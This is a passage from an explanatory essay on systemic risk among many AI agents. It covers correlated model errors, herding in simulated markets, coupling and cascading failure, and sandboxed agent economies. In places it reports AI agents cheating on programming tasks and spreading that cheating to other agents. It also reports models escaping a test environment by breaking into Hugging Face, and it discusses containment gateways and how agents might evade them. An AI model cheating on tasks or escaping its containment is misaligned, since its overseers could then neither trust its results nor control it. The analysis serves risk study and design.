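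Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best applicants least often when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' scores were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but accuracy mattered more than variety. A single shared model did have advantages for applicants. Those who got offers tended to get several, so they ended up at firms they liked more. Applicants also had less to gain from sending many applications. Sending 30 instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

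### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Having the same developer added only two to seven percentage points.

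Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the effective-number formula, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s, and found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

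None of these results includes people who took the same test. Most law students may also choose the wrong answers that most models choose.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

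The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between these figures. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads would therefore have identical errors on every toss. Some of the 0.77 comes from this kind of unpredictable luck. The human figure also comes from different research.

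Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people, and found none distinguishable from ordinary learning. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect. Even before ChatGPT existed, people's errors followed a pattern across topics similar to the models', so the models may have learned some of their shared biases from people.

### How training makes answers alike

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.70, so ten agents provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Increasing the number of agents from five to 40 didn't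 make the market more accurate.

They traced much of this to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one about nine times larger. But it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a company would have good reason to keep it.

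Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, though the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest were scattered among many images, and a weaver appeared in only 13.6%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

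Their main objection is to the standard of comparison. The original paper counted two answers as similar if they scored above 0.8 on a computed measure of similarity, and 61% of pairs did so in one of its tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8, just because they answered the same question. This leaves a real but smaller effect. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper has a human sample to show whether they do so less often than models. However, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared people and models on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

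### The crowded bar

When people need to make different choices, reasoning in the same way causes another problem. In 1994 Brian Arthur described a bar called El Farol that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. Any forecast that all the customers share will be wrong, because they all act on it. If they all expect the bar to be empty, they all go and it is packed.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran this problem 43 times with three or four agents, for 30 to 100 rounds each. An agent gained a point if it went and the bar had room, or if it stayed away and the bar was too full. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents had information on the bar's capacity and recent attendance but could not communicate.

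With four agents and room for two, the bar was too full in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 73% with larger ones. If each agent had tossed a coin, the figure would have been 31%. Mori and Johnson also tested groups of three large models with room for one, giving all three the same personality.

| How the three agents chose | Rounds in which the bar was too full |
|---|---|
| Cautious personality | 25% |
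| At random, going one time in three | 26% |
| At random, going half the time | 50% |
| Contrarian personality | 70% |
| Trend-following personality | 81% |
| Optimistic personality | 89% |

A sentence of instructions therefore changed the result more than model size did. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the model-size comparison is uncertain, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the agents added randomness.

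The coin toss is a demanding standard because the agents were told to maximize their own points, not to keep the bar from overfilling. If four selfish players each went at random with the same probability, and none could gain by changing its own probability, each would go about 65% of the time and the bar would be too full in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about that well, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

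By Mori and Johnson's measure, the agents' choices within each group were also almost uncorrelated from round to round. Instead, most of the agents went too often. If three agents each independently went 80% of the time, then in about 90% of rounds they would overfill a bar with room for one. A shared tendency can therefore cause crowding even when choices are almost uncorrelated.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which agents collectively left capacity unused after all of them had evidence that it had increased.

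### Herding in simulated markets

In a market, agreement among agents can be useful if they agree on the truth. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading situations and compared their responses after removing the part that pushed the price towards its true value. Averaging what remained across any number of models could reduce the variance to no less than about half that of a single model, which is the reduction expected from two independent models. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Sharing a developer made no detectable difference, although with only 21 pairs of models a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

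They then put three of the models into simulated markets alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was good, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. In another version, every agent received eight comments each round with the claim that the published estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI agents, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

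This was a severe test, because the false comments were unanimous, never stopped and included instructions on how to trade. Random traders are also an odd comparison, because they don't read the news and so can't be misled by it. Human investors who heard the same false story from eight sources every day might have done just as badly.

Central banks are now building a more realistic test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In a simulated financial market, asset managers based on language models and others that follow fixed rules will divide money among investments under controlled conditions. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they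 also plan to study stress, test interventions, and produce a working prototype and a report. The project began in June 2026 and has not yet published results.

Breeden said the work should help identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Even a small feature may matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and let each one move after reading a description of where the others were. GPT agents always ended up together when the description was a numerical summary, and never when it was a histogram. The result reversed for Claude agents when the pull between agents was strong. A trading platform could cause or prevent herding by changing how it displays prices.

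Project Logos has one gap as described, which is that it compares language models with fixed rules and not with human managers.

### Compared with people

Human judgment is far from independent. Fund managers read the same newspapers and are more likely to lose their jobs for being wrong alone than for being wrong with everyone else. In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students factual questions and let some of them see other people's estimates. The answers of those who saw the estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate.

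Herding can even be sensible. If two diners have already chosen the restaurant on the left, a third may reasonably follow them even though her guidebook slightly favours the one on the right. If everyone after her does the same, the whole queue's choice depends on what the first two diners believed.

AI agents may resist this kind of herding better than people do. When researchers repeated a classic herding experiment with language models, the models relied more on their private information than people had, although instructions to maximize profit could make them follow the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* found a trade-off in models' trading strategies, which were less biased than people's but also less varied.

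The average of a large crowd's estimates has a variance of rσ², where σ² is the variance of individual errors and r is the correlation between them, so greater accuracy can make up for higher correlation. Suppose people's estimates of a share's value typically miss by £20, with a correlation of 0.2, while models' estimates miss by £10, with a correlation of 0.7. The average of a large crowd would typically miss by £8.90 for people and £8.40 for models, so the models would do slightly better despite being much more alike. Comparing rσ² is therefore fairer than comparing correlation alone, but hardly any of the measurements so far allow this for people and models doing the same task.

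One direct comparison of AI agents with people is less favourable to the models. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that, after the same warning, people took the emptier road and the agents left it unused.

Similarity also helps when agents need to make the same choice. Suppose two agents must meet in a city but cannot communicate, and 80% of agents would pick the central station. They meet at least 64% of the time, whereas two agents choosing at random among ten places would meet 10% of the time. But if 1,000 drivers choose between two equal roads and 80% of their agents prefer the same one, that road gets 800 cars and the other gets 200. Agents that reason alike may also find it easier to reach agreements and to predict that the other side will keep them. Whether this benefits anyone else depends on the agreement, since it could also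 help companies' agents form and maintain a cartel.

### Keeping judgments different

The easiest remedy is to vary agents' instructions. Begin and colleagues gave their ten agents different roles, such as a sceptic and an expert in the subject. The correlation between errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.6 to about 2, with no loss of accuracy. Increasing the randomness of some agents' answers reduced the correlation by about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Using agents from different model families reduced the correlation the most, to 0.40, but even then the ten agents were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges.

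Rewording a request has a similarly limited effect on open-ended answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of what most models would write and then do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

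An agent can help prevent crowding by using real randomness. If a road has room for 60% of the cars, each agent can take it with a probability of 60%. Language models are poor at making random choices themselves, and *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) finds that details shared across their prompts make them worse at it. Mori and Johnson therefore suggest letting the model set the probability and having a random number generator make the final choice.

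Giving agents different information may help more than any of this, because it adds knowledge as well as variety. A shopping agent that remembers how its owner's last three kettles broke has information that no other agent has, whereas agents that all read the same reviews have the same information even if their instructions give them different roles.

Firms have little reason to choose different models for the sake of variety, because each wants the most accurate model it can get and the benefit of variety goes mostly to others, as it did in Ann's case. Somebody who can see the whole market would have to measure how similar its agents are. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold many models' answers to the same questions, so their operators could publish how often any two models fail together.

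## Loose coupling: keeping a local failure local

Agents that make different mistakes can still fail together if one agent's failure makes others fail. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one part of a system affects the other parts. It differs from correlation, where a common cause affects many parts at once. Brick walls between terraced houses protect the neighbours when one house catches fire, but not when a hailstorm hits every roof in town.

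### Nearly separate parts

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact strongly within each unit and only weakly between units. His example is a building with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose a temperature gap between two cubicles halves every hour, while a gap between two rooms halves every two days. After eight hours, an 8°C gap between cubicles has shrunk to 0.03°C, but one between rooms is still about 7°C. Each room reaches a nearly even temperature first, almost independently of the others, and the whole building does so weeks later.

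Simon thought most complex systems in nature and society have roughly this structure. The price of a good, for instance, depends mainly on a few related goods and on broad averages such as the general price level. He made an exception for consumers, whose spending links most industries. An AI agent that handles a household's shopping, banking and travel creates the same kind of link.

He also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, they put down their work and anything unfinished falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies in all.

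Suppose Tempus and Hora each face a 1% chance of interruption every time they add a part. Adding k parts in a row without an interruption then takes (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1)/0.01 steps on average. Tempus needs 2.32 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each small assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch. At one step a second, working nonstop, Hora finishes in 20 minutes and Tempus in 27 days.

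Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted each of Hora's attempts as taking the time needed to add five parts, although nine in ten attempts succeed and take the time needed to add ten. An AI agent can work like Hora by saving checked results at each stage of a long task, so that after a failure it has to redo only the latest stage.

Some failures, such as a false claim, can pass from agent to agent at full strength, whereas the heat from one hot room among fifty thins out as it spreads and barely warms the building. Suppose each misled agent repeats a claim to ten others. If each listener has an 8% chance of believing it, a misled agent misleads 0.8 others on average, and the claim dies out after reaching about five agents. If the chance is 12%, the average is 1.2, and there is about a one in three chance that the claim keeps spreading until it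 runs short of new agents.

### When links help and when they hurt

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied whether large systems are stable. In his model, each of n parts returns to balance by itself after a disturbance. He then linked a share C of the pairs at random. The effects were equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical strength s compared with a part's own tendency to settle. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

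s√(nC) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. Each part feels the effects of about nC others. These effects partly cancel because their signs are random, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of nC.

With C = 0.1 and s = 0.3, a system of 100 parts scores 0.95 and is stable, but one of 200 parts scores 1.34 and is unstable. The largest stable system has 111 parts. To keep 200 parts stable, a designer would have to link fewer than 5.6% of the pairs or reduce the typical strength below 0.22. If all the effects reinforce one another, as when agents sell because others have sold, none of them cancel out, so the condition becomes roughly snC < 1 and the limit falls from 111 parts to 33.

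Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, point out that many biological systems, from cells to whole ecosystems, are stable despite being large and complex. One likely reason is that real networks are not random, because today's ecosystems are those that remained after less stable combinations collapsed. Networks of AI agents are not random either, but they are too new to have gone through much of this selection. May's condition therefore gives good reason to expect some limit on safe links between agents, but it is a poor way to estimate that limit.

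Links can also make a system safer when shocks are small. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies banks that lend to one another. When shocks are small, the safest network is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank owes money to only one other. The fully linked network also becomes fragile when shocks are large, and groups of banks with few links between them are then safer.

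Suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of £10 million before it fails, and passes any further loss to the banks it owes money to. A failed bank's depositors lose money only when those banks can absorb no more.

| Loss at one bank | Every bank linked to every other | Ring | Five separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £55 million | 1 bank fails | 5 banks fail | 2 banks fail, depositors lose £35 million |
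| £145 million | 10 banks fail, depositors lose £45 million | 10 banks fail, depositors lose £45 million | 2 banks fail, depositors lose £125 million |

In the fully linked network, the smaller shock costs the other nine banks £5 million each, which they can bear. The larger one costs them £15 million each, so they all fail. Splitting the banks into separate pairs saves eight of them from the larger shock, but it concentrates the loss on the other two, whose depositors lose far more than they would in the fully linked network.

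Agents can share a financial loss in the same way if they or their principals have money to spare. Spreading a false claim among agents, however, doesn't make it any less false. But links also let agents correct one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when honest agents had posted one warning, and 2 when they had posted two.

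### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* explains why small faults become disasters in some systems. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he called them "normal" for that reason, even if they are rare. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the operators don't expect. A tightly coupled system has little slack, few substitutes and no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely does lasting harm.

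His main case was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some pumps stopped, pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed. They misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

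Perrow also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage, because people on the spot must be free to improvise in a complex system, while tight coupling requires a rehearsed response under central control. Researchers at Berkeley disagreed that accidents in such systems were inevitable. They studied two of them, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found very few serious accidents. They credited constant training and a habit of deferring in a crisis to whoever knew most about the problem.

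No one has the authority over an open market of AI agents that a captain has over an aircraft carrier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents under one organization, agents from several organizations that have agreed on rules, and agents that meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organization can shut down a system it fully controls, but when agents from different organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can address.

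### What links agents together

Common protocols make systems easier to connect. If 100 companies' systems all use different formats, connecting every pair takes 4,950 adapters. With one shared format, it takes 100. This is good for competition, but in May's terms it raises C, the share of pairs with a link. A flaw in the protocol would also expose everyone who uses it to the same failure.

Delegation also links agents. A travel-booking agent might ask a second agent to compare hotels, and the second might ask a third to read reviews. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, describes how one agent's error becomes another's trusted input and grows along the chain. If each of ten agents introduces a serious error 2% of the time and nobody checks, 18% of the results contain at least one. A check after every stage that catches 90% of errors reduces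 this to 2%. But the agents may belong to ten different firms, none of which can require a check at every stage.

Agents that never exchange a message can still affect each other through shared tools and memory. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims and reuse them later, and how repetition makes a claim look better supported. The medical review cites a test in which systems with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to such cascading errors, while decentralized systems contained local errors before they spread.

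An error usually hurts people only when an agent acts on it, so the harm depends heavily on the agent's access to payments and infrastructure. An agent acting on a false belief can waste £200 if that is its spending limit, but it could bankrupt a company if it has access to the company's bank account. Access can also let a weakness in one product harm many companies. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts with the software firm Salesforce.

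### A faulty update

The best-measured recent software failure was caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and did not involve AI agents. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent the routine update to its program for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and the fault crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

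Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies, with effects continuing into the following week. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

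The update was a common cause that crashed each of the 8.5 million machines separately. Only the disruption that followed spread along links. When an airline loses its scheduling software, for example, crews and aircraft soon end up in the wrong cities, which delays flights that had nothing to do with the original fault.

The two stages need different remedies. A gradual release helps with the first stage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, it would have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Spare crews and paper procedures help with the second stage. A gradual release would also help when an AI company updates the model behind a popular shopping agent, because otherwise every copy changes at once, even if the copies have few links between them.

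### Failures that pass between agents

In Vaid's networks of 256 AI agents, cheating spread from one agent to the next. Vaid arranged some networks in clusters, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and reshuffled the links in others. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the reshuffled ones. One would expect clustering to limit the spread, because a cheat that circulates within a cluster keeps reaching agents that have already seen it. But the experiment had little power to detect the difference, so the result is only suggestive.

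Another of Vaid's results is stronger evidence for separating agents. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's shared record was empty. Only 32% did so when the first problem's record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. This limited handover therefore transferred the work but little of the tendency to cheat.

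These were laboratory tests on programming problems. The closest real-world case is the message board from which OpenAI agents seem to have learned ways to cheat. Such a board is a shared memory, and it can spread a bad method among agents that never interact directly.

### Sandbox economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose insulating whole markets. They call a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by origin (whether they were designed or emerged by themselves) and by permeability (how easily events inside affect the human economy, and the reverse).

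| Origin | Nearly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market that uses play money | A pilot market with monitored gates |
| **Emergent** | Agents that trade together because dealing with people is difficult | Agents that trade freely in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the last of these, an emergent and highly permeable economy, unless people deliberately choose something else. They think its most significant challenge may be that agents displace human workers and widen inequality. The walls, though, are meant mainly to keep a crash among agents from spilling over into the human economy before anybody can respond.

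One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, with limits on how much can be exchanged for ordinary money. Suppose agents can convert no more than £1 million a day in total. If a faulty or dishonest agent obtains £50 million of the currency and overseers need three days to notice, no more than £3 million can leave the market. The same limit means that a business with an honest reason to withdraw £5 million has to wait at least five days.

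Exchange limits don't block every route by which a failure can spread. If pension funds hold the agents' currency as an investment, a collapse in its value hurts pensioners even though no money crosses the boundary. A false rumour or a malicious instruction can also cross in a single message.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add controls on information and walls inside the market. They are concerned that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general intelligence without anyone noticing. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. The market would consist of smaller markets separated by firewalls, much like the rooms inside rooms of Simon's building. An agent that runs code, for example, could call one with access to private data only through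 a slow, monitored gateway.

They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents. At 0.1p a message, a purchase that takes 20 messages would cost 2p more, while an agent that sent a million messages to probe for weaknesses would pay £1,000. The tax works best against failures that need a lot of traffic, and would hardly slow a form of cheating that each agent picks up from reading one bad example.

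### The pressure to open the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its value comes from what it does for people outside. But every channel that makes the market useful could also carry a failure, which they call the leakage problem. They suggest starting with small pilots, such as a university campus's energy grid, and acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

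Walls inside a market also reduce trade. One hundred agents in a single market can form 4,950 pairs, but the same agents in ten separate markets of ten can form only 450. Gateways between markets block much less trade than sealed walls. If crossing costs £1, a trade worth £20 still goes ahead, and only trades worth less than £1 disappear. Gateways can keep most of the value of trade if most of it comes from a few large trades. They keep less if it comes from millions of tiny trades, and such trades are one of the main benefits people hope for from AI agents.

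Even a boundary worth having may not last. Suppose each of 50 firms can earn an extra £1 million a year by connecting its agents directly to the outside economy, and each connection adds £3 million in expected losses, shared equally by all 50. A firm that connects gains £1 million and bears only £60,000 of the loss it causes, so every firm connects. Each then bears £3 million in expected losses and ends up £2 million worse off than if none had connected. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar problem among banks, which consider how their decisions affect their immediate creditors but not the rest of the network. Tomašev and colleagues also treat permeability as a collective action problem, because no single firm controls it.

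Some of their own recommendations add to the pressure. They want open standards to avoid walled gardens and let agents from any provider find each other and trade. Those standards also make it easy to bypass a boundary. Openness and containment are compatible only if the standards include the gates, for instance by requiring proof that an agent is within its limits before another agent will deal with it. Somebody other than the largest platform would also have to control the gates, since a company can use safety as a reason to keep out its rivals.

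### Testing whether a boundary holds

An operator could plant a harmless error inside the market, such as a price for a product that doesn't exist, and record how many outside systems repeat it and how quickly. It could also close the boundary for a day to see which outside services stop working, including any that nobody had listed as depending on the market. Finally, it could track prices after a shock. If the coupling is loose, as in Simon's building, prices inside the market should settle within minutes or hours, while prices outside should hardly move that day.

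The test should include agents that have something to gain by escaping. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment when they broke into Hugging Face. A boundary that stops accidental errors may not stop a capable agent that is looking for a way through.

The planted shocks also need to be large. In the banking example, a regulator who tested only a £55 million loss would choose the fully linked network, where one bank fails, over the separate pairs, where two fail. With a £145 million loss, all ten banks in the fully linked network would fail.

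## Should a world of many AI agents be expected to turn out well?

A regulator can test one boundary by planting a shock behind it, but nobody can test a whole world of AI agents before living in it. People therefore form their expectations partly from how earlier unplanned orders turned out. The optimistic argument runs like this:

1. Decentralized human orders, such as markets, have mostly been benign.
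2. They were benign because certain background conditions held.
3. Populations of AI agents keep those conditions or can replace them.
4. So a benign order is the better prior for a world of many AI agents.

A prior is the probability someone assigns to an outcome before considering the evidence specific to the case. The world in question is multipolar, meaning it has many powerful AI systems under different control, none of which dominates.

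Even if the premises are true, the argument has two gaps. First, people might not replace a missing condition even if they can. Second, the argument works only if the list of conditions is complete. If human orders also depended on something that nobody listed, AI agents could meet every listed condition and people could still end up worse off.

### Which orders count

In 1820 roughly three quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, and about a tenth do now. Markets spread widely in those two centuries, but so did vaccines, sewers, schools and the vote. Markets therefore didn't cause all of the decline in poverty, but few economists doubt that they caused much of it.

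The Atlantic slave trade was a decentralized market too. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and nearly two million died on the way. Many of the conditions for a benign order held among the traders. Prices transmitted information about demand between continents, courts enforced contracts, and merchants who misjudged the market went bankrupt. But the people they sold had no rights and could not leave, and the market looks like a success only if the effects on them are ignored.

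Colonial famines raise a different problem, which is that a market can respond to prices and still leave people to starve if their wages fall far behind the price of food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that during the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people under British rule, Bengal had only about 5% less food than its average over the previous five years, but wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. If rice quadruples in price while a labourer's pay rises by half, a wage that used to buy 8 kilos buys only 3. Historians dispute Sen's crop figures, and the authorities made the famine worse by seizing boats and letting provinces block rice exports.

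Defenders of markets can reply that planning has done worse, since the famine after China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions around 1960. Sen himself observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy. These replies support a narrower first premise, that markets have mostly served people who had something to sell and some say over the rules.

Goldstein and Salib defend a view close to this in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They had earlier proposed contract and property rights for AIs, and here argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real forces pushing down wages and concentrating capital, but wrongly predicted a crisis because he couldn't foresee how markets and voters would respond.

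The comparison is accurate about where industrial countries ended up, but the response took a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Parliament did not give large numbers of working men the vote until 1867.

Goldstein and Salib's claim is also comparative. They would still choose liberal institutions that achieved only 10% of the physically possible value, if nothing else did better. So someone could agree with them about institutions and still expect the future to go badly.

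### Law and services

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share human values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country that valued her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. She would care much less about how its people answered a survey about their values. As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, he argues, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because that makes them good trading partners. Once AIs are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell, and the choice becomes more like choosing a country to retire to, where they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

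In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson considers three reasons to fear AIs. The first is an inherited fear of strangers, which he dismisses because trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. The second is that richer AIs could outbid people for scarce things, and the third is war and theft. He notes that when cars arrived, most horses couldn't earn their keep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. But horses couldn't save, and Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property would let people's descendants survive. In an economy growing quickly because of AI, £20,000 earning 20% a year would become about £4.7 million in 30 years.

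This helps only people with savings, and the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. It also assumes that AIs will respect the property of people who can't defend it. Hanson expects this because AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves and could use the same law with people.

History gives some grounds for doubt. The Cherokee Nation adopted a written constitution in 1827 and relied on the same federal courts as its neighbours. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government expelled most of the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and thousands died, while settlers continued to respect one another's property. Hanson partly anticipates this danger by advising that people and AIs live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. But somebody would have to carry out that policy,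 so it is weak support for expecting a good outcome by default.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single mind with its own goals. Drexler argued that a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating, designing or checking, could provide the same abilities. In a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler recommends giving these services different abilities, knowledge and roles to keep them from colluding. Some would compete to propose solutions while others compete to find flaws, and the critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds.

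Drexler accepts in the same update that AI services bring "ample risks" and that companies would probably build general agents anyway. Companies have since built them, and a shopping agent that remembers its user and bargains with the same sellers every week lacks the protection provided by critics that keep no memory. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his more recent synthesis, still holds that people can steer even superintelligent systems through structured workflows, without giving any system an agenda of its own. This is good evidence that a safer design exists, but it is of little help in predicting whether competing companies will choose it.

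### The standard arguments for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib make the most systematic case. They examine whether each of the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold given rapid industrial growth, the settlement of space, and AI that can do most human work.

| Argument | Their judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Markets gather information | Holds | People reveal many of their wants only by choosing among real products at real prices |
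| Markets allocate goods well | Stronger | AI makes bargaining cheaper and harm to outsiders easier to measure |
| Markets reward innovation | Holds | New ideas may never run out |
| Voting pools knowledge | Weaker | Individual forecasts may become very accurate |
| Democratic leaders supply public goods | Holds | They still need the support of a majority |
| Democracy makes promises of redistribution credible | Unclear | New technology could help either rulers or rebels |
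| Voters can remove bad rulers | Stronger | The future is less certain, and dictators could live much longer |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | Stronger | The range of values may widen, and conflict may cost more |

The market arguments look weaker when agents do the choosing, because people then reveal less of what they want. Easy bargaining can also harm outsiders, as the flood of free requests did in Imas and Krishnan's simulation.

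Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about monopoly. Someone who owns most of a resource does not have a monopoly on new ways of using it, and hoarding it gives others a reason to invent substitutes. Standard Oil once dominated the oil industry and no longer does. But the US government broke it up in 1911, so this example also depends on a state strong enough to act.

The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003. The theory starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has £100 million to spend and could build a flood barrier worth £50 to every resident. If she needs the support of only 1,000 army officers, she does better by giving them £100,000 each. If she needs five million voters, the same money comes to only £20 each, so the barrier wins her more support.

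The theory also explains how democracy could fail. In a podcast interview summarized in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib say that advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might need hardly any human supporters, so she would have little reason to build the barrier.

### Processes that nobody controls

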